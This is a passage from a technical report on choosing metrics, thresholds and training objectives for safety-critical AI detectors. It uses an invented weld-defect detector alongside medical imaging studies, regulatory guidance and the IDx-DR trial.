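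Mean average precision (mAP) hides weak performance on individual defect types because it averages across them. Suppose a weld detector has an average precision of 0.98 for porosity, 0.96 for slag, 0.95 for lack of fusion and 0.71 for cracks. Its mAP is 0.90, the same score that Hawkins's traffic-sign example required. An assessor who wants to know whether the detector finds cracks would need the separate figures and the recall for cracks at the threshold in use.

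Finding and locating can also come apart in real models. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, compared eight large pretrained image models on chest X-rays. The best of them at recognising pneumothorax, Ark+, had an AUROC of 0.96. When it had to outline the pneumothorax, its Dice score was 0.43. (Dice is a close relative of IoU that divides twice the overlap by the sum of the two areas.)

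### When the missed defects are the large ones

All these metrics count every defect of a given type equally, but a large defect may burst a pipe where a small one would cause a slow leak. Suppose 90 of the 100 defects in the test are small and 10 are large. A third version of the detector, model C, finds 95 defects and raises 400 false alarms, just as model B does, but the five defects it misses are all large, while those B misses are small.

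| Model | Small defects found | Large defects found | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 85 of 90 (94.4%) | 10 of 10 (100%) | 95% |
| C | 90 of 90 (100%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 95% |

B and C have the same four counts, so they have the same accuracy, sensitivity, specificity, precision and F1, but most plant operators would prefer one to the other.

One remedy is severity weighting, which counts each defect in proportion to the harm it could do. If a large defect counts ten times as much as a small one, the 100 defects have a total weight of 190. Model B finds 185 of this, or 97%, and model C finds 140, or 74%. However, someone has to justify the factor of ten, and a weighted score still allows trade-offs, since finding ten more small defects would make up for missing another large one.

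Subgroup reporting avoids both difficulties by giving a sensitivity for each defect size, which the developer can compare with the requirement for that size. Its weakness is that a subgroup can contain too few defects to estimate sensitivity precisely. Model B found all 10 large defects, but a detector with a true detection rate of only 75% would find all 10 about 6% of the time. Splitting the results by weld type and site as well as size soon leaves subgroups with one or two defects each.

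Engineers who test inspection methods often use a probability-of-detection (POD) curve, which shares information between sizes. It gives the chance of finding a defect as a function of its size *a*. A common form is

POD(*a*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁ ln *a*))),

where the engineers choose β₀ and β₁ to fit the hits and misses in the test. With *a* in millimetres, β₀ = 0 and β₁ = 2, the curve simplifies to *a*² / (1 + *a*²). This detector would find 50% of 1 mm defects, 80% at 2 mm, 90% at 3 mm and 99% at 10 mm. If defects become dangerous at 2 mm, it falls short where it matters, whatever its average.

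The curve also shows how much the average sensitivity depends on the choice of test defects. If 90 of the test defects measured 2 mm and 10 measured 10 mm, this detector's overall sensitivity would be about 82%. With the proportions reversed, it would be 97%. A developer who finds large defects easier to collect could therefore report a higher sensitivity without changing the network.

POD curves usually assume that detection becomes more likely as defects get bigger. This is reasonable for a human looking at a film, but it may not hold for a neural network and would badly misrepresent model C. Kale and Bajwa divided 432 pneumothoraces into three equal groups by size. MedGemma found 40% of the smallest, 47% of the middle group and 55% of the largest, much as a POD curve would predict. Lingshu found 85%, 90% and 83%. These differences are small enough to be chance, but they show no benefit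 from size. Qwen2.5-VL found none, even in the largest group. An assessor should therefore ask for the hits and misses at each size as well as the fitted curve.

### Subgroups that nobody labelled

Engineers know that defect size matters, and they can measure it, but a detector may also fail on a subgroup that nobody has thought to record. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) named this problem and provided an early demonstration of it.

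A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of an existing neural network that could recognise 14 conditions in chest X-rays. The X-rays came from ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. The radiologist noticed that many of the pneumothoraces the network missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors commonly insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled the pneumothorax X-rays in the test set by whether a drain was visible, and the team measured the network's performance on each group.

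The network's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Its precision was 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without. The exact size of the AUROC gap is uncertain because the two groups were presumably compared with different negative films. If the films had been the same, the overall AUROC would be the weighted average of the two, 0.91. Drains were visible in 80% of the cases, so the overall figure hid the network's weaker performance on patients without one, who most needed the diagnosis because patients with a drain were already being treated.

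For weld films, an inspector's pen mark around a defect might be the equivalent of a drain. A detector that learned to recognise pen marks would do well on defects that somebody had already found, but this would not show that it could detect unmarked ones.

This kind of failure can also happen without a misleading clue. In the same study, a network for hip fractures found 98.1% of 643 fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find subgroups automatically, by clustering films that the network represented similarly. This worked fairly well for pneumothorax, where 17% of the films in a cluster with many errors had drains, compared with 84% in a cluster with few. On a collection of bone X-rays, the clusters did not separate the subgroups meaningfully.

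These networks are several generations old, but newer models have the same problem. Of the six models that Sourget and colleagues tested, five detected pneumothorax better in images with chest drains than in images without them. Their area under the precision–recall curve, adjusted for how common the condition was, was 0.09 to 0.30 higher with drains. The sixth model performed close to chance on pneumothorax. This study also used images from ChestX-ray14, so it does not confirm the finding at other hospitals.

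In the films that Li and colleagues used, a chest tube was present in 74% of the pneumothorax cases and 11% of the others. A program that only looked for a tube would therefore have a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 89%. Li and colleagues concluded from their own subgroup analysis that the models did use this shortcut. The evidence in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) is weaker. Among ChestX-ray14 films without a pneumothorax, MedCLIP's confidence that there was one was somewhat higher if the film showed a tube, but it stayed below 0.25 either way. In a second collection, PadChest, its confidence for films with a tube but no pneumothorax peaked at 0.42 partway through the network, but by the end of the network it was similar for all groups.

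Standard subgroup reports may reveal a performance gap but not its cause. Earlier research had found that pneumothorax models performed differently on men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) showed that chest drains were not equally common in the two sexes. When the researchers balanced the data to make drains equally common, the performance difference was no longer statistically significant. A developer who had seen only the figures for men and women might have collected more X-rays of the sex on which the model performed worse, which would not have helped much. Subgroups can also overlap this way in mammography. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that architectural distortion, a subtle disturbance in the pattern of breast tissue, raised the risk of a missed abnormality even after allowing for breast density, race and age.

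Developers can only split results by properties they have recorded, so *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises them to mark relevant subsets in the test data, for instance by scanner or medical characteristics. But according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), performance can also drop because of properties of the image signal that never appear in clinical records. Clustering may miss these properties too, because training tends to make a network's internal features insensitive to them. Having an expert look through the missed cases, as the radiologist did in 2019, is still a sensible check that takes little effort, although it can also overlook rare subgroups.

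### Is choosing a metric a value judgement?

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", where accuracy means how well the system does its intended job, not its share of correct verdicts. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) argues that measurement alone cannot establish what level is appropriate. The paper identifies four choices a developer must make: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and what score is good enough. It calls these choices "techno-normative" because each is a technical decision that also settles which errors and risks are acceptable. Its main example is software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Anyone who judges this software by its share of correct verdicts implicitly treats an undetected melanoma as no worse than a false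 alarm over a harmless mole.

Compared with model A, model B finds 25 more defects and raises 350 more false alarms, or 14 for each extra defect. B is the better choice only for someone who thinks that finding a defect is worth more than 14 unnecessary readings. The developer can measure how long the readings take. At five minutes each, 350 of them take about 29 hours. But the developer cannot tell from the test results whether finding 25 more defects justifies 29 hours of a radiographer's time. Choosing by accuracy gives a missed defect and a false alarm equal weight, probably without anyone having discussed it.

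A more elaborate formula still requires judgement, and can make that judgement harder to see. The F-score has a general version, Fβ, in which a larger β gives more weight to recall. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that the effect of β is not linear, so it is difficult to translate a priority into a value. In the weld example, a developer who chose F2 to emphasise missed defects would get 0.67 for model A and 0.53 for model B. Model B scores higher only when β exceeds about 3.05, and a developer seems unlikely to arrive at that value by thinking about the consequences of leaks.

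The claim needs a qualification where the developer has derived a requirement from a hazard. Once the plant has set its limit of 1 defective weld in 10,000 and derived the detector's 90% target from it, model A is unacceptable however much false alarms cost. Sensitivity is then the right metric because it measures what the requirement limits. Setting the limit still involves a value judgement, but it is better made there than in the choice of metric, because engineers, regulators and people who live near the plant can discuss how many defective welds are tolerable without knowing what an F-score is.

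Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues support their argument with analysis and examples, but give no evidence of how developers or regulators actually choose metrics. Their practical advice is still sound. They favour reporting metrics separately because a combined score hides how much weight each one received. They accept that separate reporting doesn't remove the need for judgement, since the developer must still decide how strict to make the acceptance threshold for each metric.

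### Two regulators' lists

Two recent documents list metrics that developers can choose from, and neither is binding. The *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) is a draft from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of regulators from several countries. It describes itself as neither regulation nor guidance. The other document is a guide to the AI Act's accuracy requirement from AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI. It serves as interim guidance until the EU adopts a harmonised standard.

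| Metric | IMDRF draft | AESIA guide |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, precision, recall, F1, AUROC | Yes | Yes |
| Specificity | No | Yes |
| The four counts (confusion matrix) | No | Yes |
| Precision–recall curve and the area under it | No | Yes |
| Intersection-over-union | No | Yes |
| Calibration error | No | No |
| Mean average precision | No | No |
| Detection rate by size | No | No |

AESIA's list is much longer and is organised by type of model, with further entries for tasks such as clustering and speech recognition. The most useful item for an assessor is the confusion matrix, which AESIA says developers of binary classifiers should report. An assessor can use its four counts to calculate all five metrics in the first part of this section and see that model A misses 30 defects. The English version sometimes uses "accuracy" for what is evidently precision, as in "accuracy and recall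 curve".

Neither document matches metrics to hazards. AESIA's guide tells developers to choose metrics that reflect the system's purpose and the risks they have identified, and gives the example of software that sorts complaints into true and false. The risk is that the software classifies a true complaint as false, so the person who made it does not get proper treatment. The developer selects AUROC, which is a weak choice because it does not show how many true complaints the software rejects at the threshold in use. The share of true complaints that the software recognises would address the risk directly. Later in the guide, the developer adds the confusion matrix to the documentation, which partly fixes the problem.

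IMDRF gives a shorter list but more guidance on judging the results. It says that whether a score is good enough depends on how serious the condition is, whether earlier or later checks can catch errors, and whether the output triggers any automatic action. An assessor could apply the same considerations to the weld detector, with its radiographer and final check.

The documents also differ on subgroups. The AI Act, which AESIA follows, requires accuracy figures for specific persons or groups of persons. This would cover men and women with a pneumothorax, but not obviously patients with and without a drain, and it does not apply to small and large weld defects. IMDRF's examples of subgroups include disease subtypes and sites of use as well as demographics. These examples are more helpful for an industrial detector because they would lead a developer to consider defect types and plants. The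 AI Act separately requires developers to explain why their metrics suit the system, and a developer who reported only model C's overall sensitivity would find this hard.

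## Choosing the operating point and the acceptance threshold

"Threshold" can mean two different numbers in a detector's safety case. The decision threshold fixes the operating point, and the acceptance threshold is the test result the detector must achieve at that point. A developer may adjust the decision threshold as often as it likes before the final test, but if it lowers the acceptance threshold because the detector falls short, it has changed what counts as safe enough.

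### A cost rule for raising the alarm

Take a film with probability *p* of showing a dangerous defect. If the detector flags it, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false alarm. If the detector clears it, the expected cost is *p* × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a miss. Flagging is cheaper when

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally serious, the detector should flag films with a defect probability above 50%. If a miss is 99 times as serious as a false alarm, it should flag every film above 1%.

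The same reasoning applies to choosing between two hypothetical models, A and B. On 10,000 welds, A misses 30 defects and raises 50 false alarms, while B misses 5 defects and raises 400 false alarms. The table gives the total cost of each model's errors as a multiple of the cost of one false alarm.

| Cost of one miss | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 false alarms | 200 | 425 |
| 14 false alarms | 470 | 470 |
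| 100 false alarms | 3,050 | 900 |

B costs less than A whenever a miss costs more than 14 times as much as a false alarm. If A and B are the same network at two decision thresholds, B flags 375 films that A clears, and 25 of these, or one in 15, show a defect. The cost rule gives the same fraction, 1 / (1 + 14).

If a radiographer costs £60 an hour and needs five minutes per film, a false alarm costs £5. B is then better if a miss costs more than £70. The plant's final check stops nine in ten missed defects, so, ignoring the cost of late repairs, B is better if a defective weld in service does more than £700 of harm on average.

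The rule assumes that the probabilities are calibrated for the plant. Suppose half the training films showed defects, and the network's scores are well calibrated for that mixture. At a plant where 1% of welds are defective, a score of 0.5 then means a 1% chance of a defect. To flag films with a chance above one in 15, the developer would need to set the decision threshold at about 0.88.

Adelard advises against relying on such scores, so counting errors on validation films, as in the table, is the safer method. It doesn't need calibrated scores, but the developer must still adjust the counts to the plant's defect rate. If only one weld in 1,000 were defective, a miss would have to be about 141 times as bad as a false alarm before B became the better choice.

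The rule also weights every miss equally, which is wrong for model C, whose missed defects were all large. It weights the four-hundredth false alarm the same as the first, although a radiographer with a long queue may start to read flagged films carelessly. Finally, it assumes that the radiographer recognises every real defect that the detector flags.

If a hazard analysis has set a minimum sensitivity, the developer can apply the cost rule only to operating points that meet it. To be likely to pass the test, the detector also needs a true sensitivity some margin above that minimum. To show a sensitivity of at least 90% with 95% confidence on 100 defective films, it must find at least 96. A detector with a true sensitivity of 95% would pass only 44% of the time, and one with 98% would pass about 95% of the time. A developer with a small test set may therefore have to choose a more sensitive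 operating point, and accept more false alarms, to be reasonably sure of passing.

### Error trade-offs in ONR's trial

ONR discussed this balance with the companies in its trial but did not propose a formula for it. It expects the plant to reduce the risk from missed defects by other means. It also wants developers to consider the operating point when they write the system's requirements, before there is a model whose results could influence the choice. The Australian Government's *Statement 12*, part of a technical standard for its agencies, similarly requires them to work out the harm from each kind of error and document the trade-offs.

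The trial's other use case included sorting nuclear waste, where the main concern is misconsignment (putting waste in the wrong category). At present, people pick out particular items by eye and check them with a gamma detector, and according to ONR this results in zero misconsignments. The companies want an AI component to do the visual step faster without losing accuracy. The component currently detects about 80% of the items.

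The gamma detector would check the items the AI picks out, so it should expose false alarms. It would not find the 20% the AI overlooks unless it also checked the remaining waste. The companies would therefore have to accept many more false alarms, improve the model or add a check on the remaining waste.

ONR suggests measuring both error rates under strict controls during trials or early operation, then relaxing the controls that prove unnecessary. This is sensible, but the miss rate is difficult to measure because somebody has to search the waste that the AI has passed. If these searches stop, the plant's operators will no longer know whether the miss rate is rising.

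### Four grounds for an acceptance threshold

The invented detector's 90% threshold comes from a risk target, which the developer derived from the number of defective welds the plant can tolerate. A risk target is the ground most directly connected to harm, but the resulting threshold depends on accurate inputs. If 2% of welds are defective instead of 1%, the detector can miss no more than 5% of the defects if it is to meet the target, and a threshold of 90% would let through twice the tolerable number. The developer can repeat the calculation for a plausible range of inputs and choose a threshold that meets the target under the least favourable ones.

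A risk target can also allow safety to get worse. Suppose the radiographers who now read every film find 94% of dangerous defects. A detector that finds 91% would meet the target, but it would miss 50% more dangerous defects than the radiographers do. This is a reason to use the existing process's performance as the threshold, as the draft Annex 22 to the EU's rules on medicines manufacturing proposes.

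But the existing process may be poor or unmeasured. This problem arose in the AI Airlock, a programme in which Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, works with developers of medical AI. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) says that some of its expert advisers suggested automated transcription should make fewer than one error in 100. Clinicians acknowledged that they could not guarantee more than 99% accuracy in their own transcription.

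A fair comparison therefore requires testing the old and new processes on the same cases. Even then, processes with equal error rates may not be equally safe, because one might misspell names while the other gets doses wrong. Participants in the programme preferred to combine the frequency of errors with their severity. A developer can also set a minimum standard so that a bad process does not justify an equally bad replacement.

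An acceptance threshold based on expert human performance can be less demanding than it sounds, because experts can be inaccurate. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier studies of ophthalmologists looking for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. In three studies, the doctors found on average 33%, 34% and 73% of the cases that a detailed reading of retinal photographs would identify. A system that matched the doctors in either of the first two studies would still miss about two-thirds of these cases.

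The opposite problem arises when the AI sees more than the experts. Octopath, a product in the Airlock that analyses tissue slides from cancer patients, reportedly detected 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did. Molecular staining indicated that a high proportion of its detections were real. In a test that used the pathologists' labels as the truth, every extra cell would count as a false alarm. (These figures served to illustrate a point at a workshop, so they are weak evidence about the product.)

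The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, which is not a policy statement, reports that participants still accepted agreement with humans as a benchmark if the developer justifies it. Where the AI outperforms people, they wanted supporting scientific evidence, clinical trials or patient survival data. This is a good approach in principle, but survival data can take years to collect.

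The last possible basis for the threshold is the best available alternative, which might be another AI system, an ultrasonic examination or a second radiographer. If regulators insisted on matching the best, they could keep out a system that would improve on current practice, and the standard would rise with every new product. The comparison is more useful for weighing the options open to this plant than as a pass mark. ONR expects risk assessments to compare AI with alternatives, though it accepts that there is often little real-world data for this. The MHRA's report recommends working out how to define the "state of the art" centrally for key AI technologies. A central definition would make it harder for developers to choose a weak competitor for comparison.

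A developer can combine these grounds. For the invented detector, the risk target and the radiographers' 94% could both serve as minimum levels, and the alternatives would show whether the plant could reasonably do better.

### As low as reasonably practicable

In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". People in the industry usually call this reducing risks to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. ONR's guide for its inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, explains the usual test, which comes from the 1949 court case *Edwards v National Coal Board*. An employer must adopt a further safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Whether the employer can afford the measure is irrelevant. However, the UK Government's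 *Ways of Working* (2025) stresses that the duty does not mean minimising risk at any cost.

Meeting a fixed threshold may therefore not be enough. ONR's numerical targets each have two levels. Risks above the Basic Safety Level are unacceptable, and risks below the Basic Safety Objective are "broadly acceptable". A new plant that meets the Basic Safety Level still has to adopt any further measure that is reasonably practicable. ONR doesn't usually ask for more once risks are below the Basic Safety Objective, but the legal duty remains. A risk can also be as low as reasonably practicable and still be unacceptable.

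Suppose the invented detector has a sensitivity of 95% at its operating point and has passed its test. Lowering the decision threshold would raise the sensitivity to 97% but add 200 false alarms per 10,000 welds. At £5 each, these would cost £1,000. If 100 in every 10,000 welds are defective, the detector would find two more of them. The final check would have stopped nine in ten of those, so 0.2 fewer defective welds would enter service. The plant would therefore pay £5,000 for each additional defective weld it kept out of service.

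Under an ordinary cost–benefit comparison, the plant could reject the change if such a weld did less than £5,000 of harm on average. The gross disproportion test makes rejection harder to justify. The law doesn't define a factor by which the cost must exceed the benefit, but ONR's guide quotes some that John Locke, a former head of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, suggested at a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. For risks to workers, he suggested a factor of up to three. For risks to the public, he suggested about two when the risk is low and around ten when it is higher. With a factor of ten, the plant could reject the change only if the average harm was below £500.

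In the cost rule, this means multiplying C_FN by the factor. With a factor of ten, model B becomes the better choice when a miss costs more than 1.4 false alarms. The calculation can support an argument, but ONR does not accept cost–benefit analysis as the sole justification. It regards the test as mainly qualitative and wants the employer to explain what further measures it could take and why it should not take them.

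In many familiar situations, an employer can rely on relevant good practice, meaning controls that normally reduce a risk far enough. ONR stresses that this differs from best practice, which goes beyond what the law requires. The weld industry's standard of 90% detection at 95% confidence might count as good practice for established inspection methods. For a novel method such as AI, ONR would usually treat good practice only as the starting point for a more detailed argument.

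### IDx-DR: a trial with thresholds fixed in advance

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first medical AI system it allowed to give a diagnostic result without a clinician interpreting the images. IDx-DR examines retinal photographs for more than mild diabetic retinopathy, and patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist. The evidence came from the trial by Abràmoff and colleagues, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten US primary care sites in 2017. IDx, the developer, paid for the trial.

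The developer, IDx, fixed the software and its decision threshold before the trial. An outside company held the system and the results so that IDx could not access either until the data was final. Three readers at a specialist centre graded separate, more detailed photographs without knowing the system's results.

The investigators discussed the endpoints with the FDA beforehand. For each metric, they set a lower value that the trial had to rule out statistically and a higher value as the goal.

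| Metric | Value to rule out | Goal | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

The system found 173 of the 198 patients with the disease who had usable results, or 87.4%. The 87.2% figure comes from a statistical model. The trial met its success criteria because both intervals lie above the values it had to rule out. The investigators describe the sensitivity as exceeding 85%, but only the estimate does, and the interval includes 85%, so the true sensitivity could be a few points below that goal. The system would have had to find about 180 of the 198 patients for the whole interval to lie above 85%.

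Missing results could also have made the system look better than it was, because forty participants had no completed grading from the specialist centre. When Abràmoff and colleagues recalculated the results as if the system had been wrong about all forty, sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with an interval of 76.7% to 84.2%. The whole interval is still above 75%.

They also left out 33 people whose photographs the system rejected as too poor, ten of whom had the disease. If nobody followed up those ten, screening would have detected 173 of the 208 patients with the disease, or 83%. If clinics referred everyone with unusable photographs, the figure would be 88%. The safety of the whole service therefore depends partly on what clinics do when the system rejects a photograph.

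The choice of patients may also have raised the measured sensitivity. To get enough cases, the investigators recruited extra people with poorly controlled diabetes partway through the trial, as the protocol allowed, and these people made up 101 of the 198 patients with the disease. The investigators expected this recruitment to bring in more severe cases, but they corrected only the specificity for it, not the sensitivity. If severe cases are easier to detect, the sensitivity in an ordinary clinic could be lower. They found no significant effect of blood sugar control on sensitivity, but with only 25 missed patients in all, they could easily have overlooked a moderate effect.

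The system detected 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, so most of the cases it missed were less urgent. An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, ten percentage points higher than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the more detailed reference photographs and to newly trained camera operators. An acceptance threshold based on the laboratory result would have been unrealistically high for the clinics.

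The trial compared the system's results with expert gradings of photographs. It did not measure whether anyone's sight improved, or report how many patients were later treated or kept their vision. There is good evidence that early detection helps, so a benefit is plausible, but only if patients see the specialist and get treated. The trial also did not compare the system directly with ophthalmologists, whose low detection rates came from other studies. The investigators justify the 85% goal by the expected number of participants and regulatory requirements, not by calculating how much sight loss the missed cases would cause.

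Later research has come closer to measuring benefit to patients. According to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, the randomised ACCESS trial found that autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%, although this result doesn't show whether screening protected their sight.

A claim that thresholds were fixed in advance is convincing only if the dates support it. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, a study of a successor to IDx-DR, reports that enrolment began on 3 March 2023 and that the endpoints were registered publicly on 29 March. An assessor could reasonably ask for a protocol dated before the first patient enrolled, although the delay doesn't show that anyone changed the endpoints.

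### Thresholds that are both clinically and statistically sound

The second phase of the AI Airlock ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and examined seven products. The MHRA concluded that a statistically detectable change in performance is not the same as a clinically important one. Its report recommends that manufacturers give both statistical and clinical reasons for the thresholds they use to accept a product and to trigger a review once it is in use.

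A drop in performance can be statistically significant without mattering to patients, or the reverse. With 50,000 positive cases, a drop in sensitivity from 95% to 94.6% would be statistically significant, but it might not matter to patients if the additional missed cases were mild. With 20 positive cases, a drop from 95% to 85% would mean about three misses instead of one. A system whose sensitivity was still 95% would miss three or more about 8% of the time, so three misses would not be statistically significant at the conventional 5% level.

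Eye2Gene, a system for detecting genetic eye diseases, is hard to monitor because patients are few, outcomes can take a long time to appear, and genetic tests often fail to settle the diagnosis. Waiting for statistical significance could leave a harmful decline in performance unnoticed, but reacting to every missed case would cause many needless investigations. One option is to agree in advance that two or three serious misses will trigger a clinical review, whether or not the number is statistically significant.

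Octopath's sensitivity was about 91%, but it varied notably from week to week. The report attributes this variation to changes in the patients. A developer should also check how much variation chance would produce. With 100 positive cases a week, a system with a constant true sensitivity of 91% would often score anywhere between 85% and 97%. An annual average would hide a bad month, while a stable system would miss a weekly pass mark of 90% in many weeks.

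Subgroups also need thresholds. DeepX, which develops a system for assessing skin lesions, found this when it considered patients with different skin tones. For NHS software that summarises patients' hospital stays, automated scores for completeness and readability helped with monitoring but could not replace clinicians' judgement of which omissions matter. The MHRA also found that a language model acting as judge was not enough on its own.

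Participants in the diagnostics workshop agreed that sensitivity and specificity should remain essential, and that developers could add measures of agreement if they could justify them. They disagreed about whether manufacturers or regulators should choose the metrics. The final report leaves the choice and its justification to manufacturers, and recommends that the MHRA publish worked examples. The report's evidence comes from the developers' own case studies and expert discussion, which are more useful for identifying where thresholds fail than for showing which values would protect patients.

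## Choosing what training and model selection optimise

Before a detector's acceptance test, its developer has optimised several quantities, and often none of them is the one the test measures. The invented weld detector must find at least 90% of dangerous defects, but its developer trained it to reduce cross-entropy loss and then chose between versions by their accuracy on the validation films. Model A has higher accuracy than model B, even though A misses 30 defects in 100 and B misses 5. The developer would therefore discard B, the safer detector, before even a careful acceptance test could assess it.

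### Seven decisions and the numbers behind them

| Decision | Number that usually drives it | Who normally records it |
|---|---|---|
| Network weights | Average loss on the training films | The training software, automatically |
| Class weights or sampling rates | How rare defects are, or what a miss costs | The engineer, in a settings file |
| Regularisation (a penalty on complex models) | Validation loss | The engineer, in a settings file |
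| Early stopping | Validation loss | The training software logs when, but seldom why |
| Hyperparameters, such as the number of layers | Validation score, often accuracy | Search software, or nobody if the engineer tries values by hand |
| Choice among finished models | Validation score | The development team, in a report |
| Decision threshold | Misses and false alarms on validation films | The development team, and later the operator if it can change the setting |

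In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) ask developers to collect these records in a model development log, where they justify each key decision and explain how it affected the model. In one of their examples, training stops when the loss has stayed within a small margin for ten iterations. In another, the developer adds a penalty for the number of neurons to get the simplest adequate model. In *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network, also expects developers to justify the hyperparameters, including how they split the data.

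These are sensible engineering reasons, but none of them concerns a hazard. Suppose cracks appear in one training film in 1,000. If the average loss on those films halves from 2.0 to 1.0, the average loss over all films falls by only 0.001. A stopping rule could easily treat that as no progress and end training while the detector was still getting better at finding cracks. Plotting the loss separately for films with cracks would show the improvement.

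### Why training does not count missed defects

Gradient descent cannot directly minimise the number of missed defects, because it relies on how the penalty changes when a network weight changes slightly, and a count of misses usually doesn't change at all. Suppose a defective film scores 0.48 and the decision threshold is 0.5. If a small step raises the score to 0.49, the detector still misses the defect and the count stays the same, but the cross-entropy penalty falls from 0.734 to 0.713. Cross-entropy is therefore used as a surrogate loss, which is a smooth quantity that stands in for a count.

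The surrogate and the count can rank two versions of the detector differently. Suppose the first version gives two defective films scores of 0.55 each, and the second gives them 0.95 and 0.45. The first finds both defects and the second misses one. But the second has the lower average penalty, 0.42 against 0.60, because cross-entropy penalises the confident 0.95 very little.

Ordinary cross-entropy also treats a miss and an equally confident false alarm alike. A developer can change this with a class weight *w*:

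loss = −*w* ln(*s*) for a film with a defect, and −ln(1 − *s*) for a film without one.

With *w* = 99, a defective weld that scores 0.1 gets a penalty of 228 instead of 2.30. A developer might choose 99 because a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, or because 1% of the films show defects and this weight gives the two classes equal influence. An assessor should ask which reason applies. If the developer chose the weight only to balance the classes and then set the decision threshold at 0.5, the detector will still behave as if a miss were 99 times as harmful as a false alarm.

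The class weight also changes what a score means. For a film with a true defect probability *q*, the expected weighted loss is lowest when the score is

*s* = *wq* / (*wq* + 1 − *q*).

With *w* = 99, a film with a 1% chance of a defect should score 0.50, and one with a 50% chance should score 0.99. A radiographer might read 0.99 as near certainty, but about half of the welds with that score would have no defect. A developer who knows *w* can recover the probability from the score *s* as *q* = *s* / (*s* + *w*(1 − *s*)).

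### Weighting during training or afterwards

If the network learned the true probabilities both times, flagging every film that scores above 0.5 after weighted training would give the same verdicts as flagging every film that scores above 0.01 after unweighted training. In practice the network learns imperfectly, and the weights affect what it learns.

Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, compared the two methods on chest X-rays. They trained some networks with a weight of 99 to 1 on one condition. They trained others without weights, then adjusted the outputs with the formula above. They judged both sets of networks by the weighted loss, which should favour those trained to reduce it. They also calculated a utility score that credits correct verdicts in proportion to the class weights. The figures are averages over five training runs.

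| Condition given extra weight | Weighted loss: weights in training | Weighted loss: weights afterwards | Utility: weights in training | Utility: weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |

Adding the weights afterwards gave a lower loss for all four conditions and a higher utility for two. Autor and colleagues argue that this is because, under heavy weighting, learning can reduce the loss only slightly. With a weight of 99, the best score for a film with a 30% chance of disease is 0.977, and for one with a 70% chance it is 0.996. Telling these films apart barely lowers the loss, so gradient descent does little to improve the distinction.

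The experiment covers X-rays and one collection of everyday photographs. It measures utility rather than sensitivity, so it doesn't show how many more cases of pneumonia a hospital would catch. A lower loss may also not lead to better decisions. In the photographs, applying the weights after training cut the loss for cats by 27% but raised the utility only from 0.988 to 0.989. Autor and colleagues also accept that weighted training might work better where early learning is very easy. Still, a developer who claims that class weights make a detector safer should have compared it with an unweighted detector at the same number of false alarms.

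Weighting doesn't always make calibration worse. In *Too Sure to Be Safe* (2026), a study of software that looks for anomalies in computer logs, class weights reduced the model's calibration error and lowered its confidence in its wrong answers from 0.996 to 0.718. A likely reason is that the model was badly overconfident without the weights, whereas the formula describes a network that has learned the true probabilities. Unweighted training doesn't guarantee good calibration. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) simulated classifiers trained on 1,000 examples and found that their probabilities became more inflated as one class became rarer.

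Instead of weighting the loss, a developer can change how often each kind of film appears in training. Adelard suggests that the training data for a leak monitor might contain more leaks than the plant would ever produce. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) tested several ways of doing this on five datasets, using models that combine many decision trees. SMOTE, which creates new examples of the rare class by interpolating between real ones, did little harm to calibration and usually improved the ranking of cases enough to justify it. Discarding examples of the common class did much more harm, especially when the rare class was very rare. With 100 defective films among 10,000, a developer who balanced the classes this way would discard 9,800 films and train on the remaining 200.

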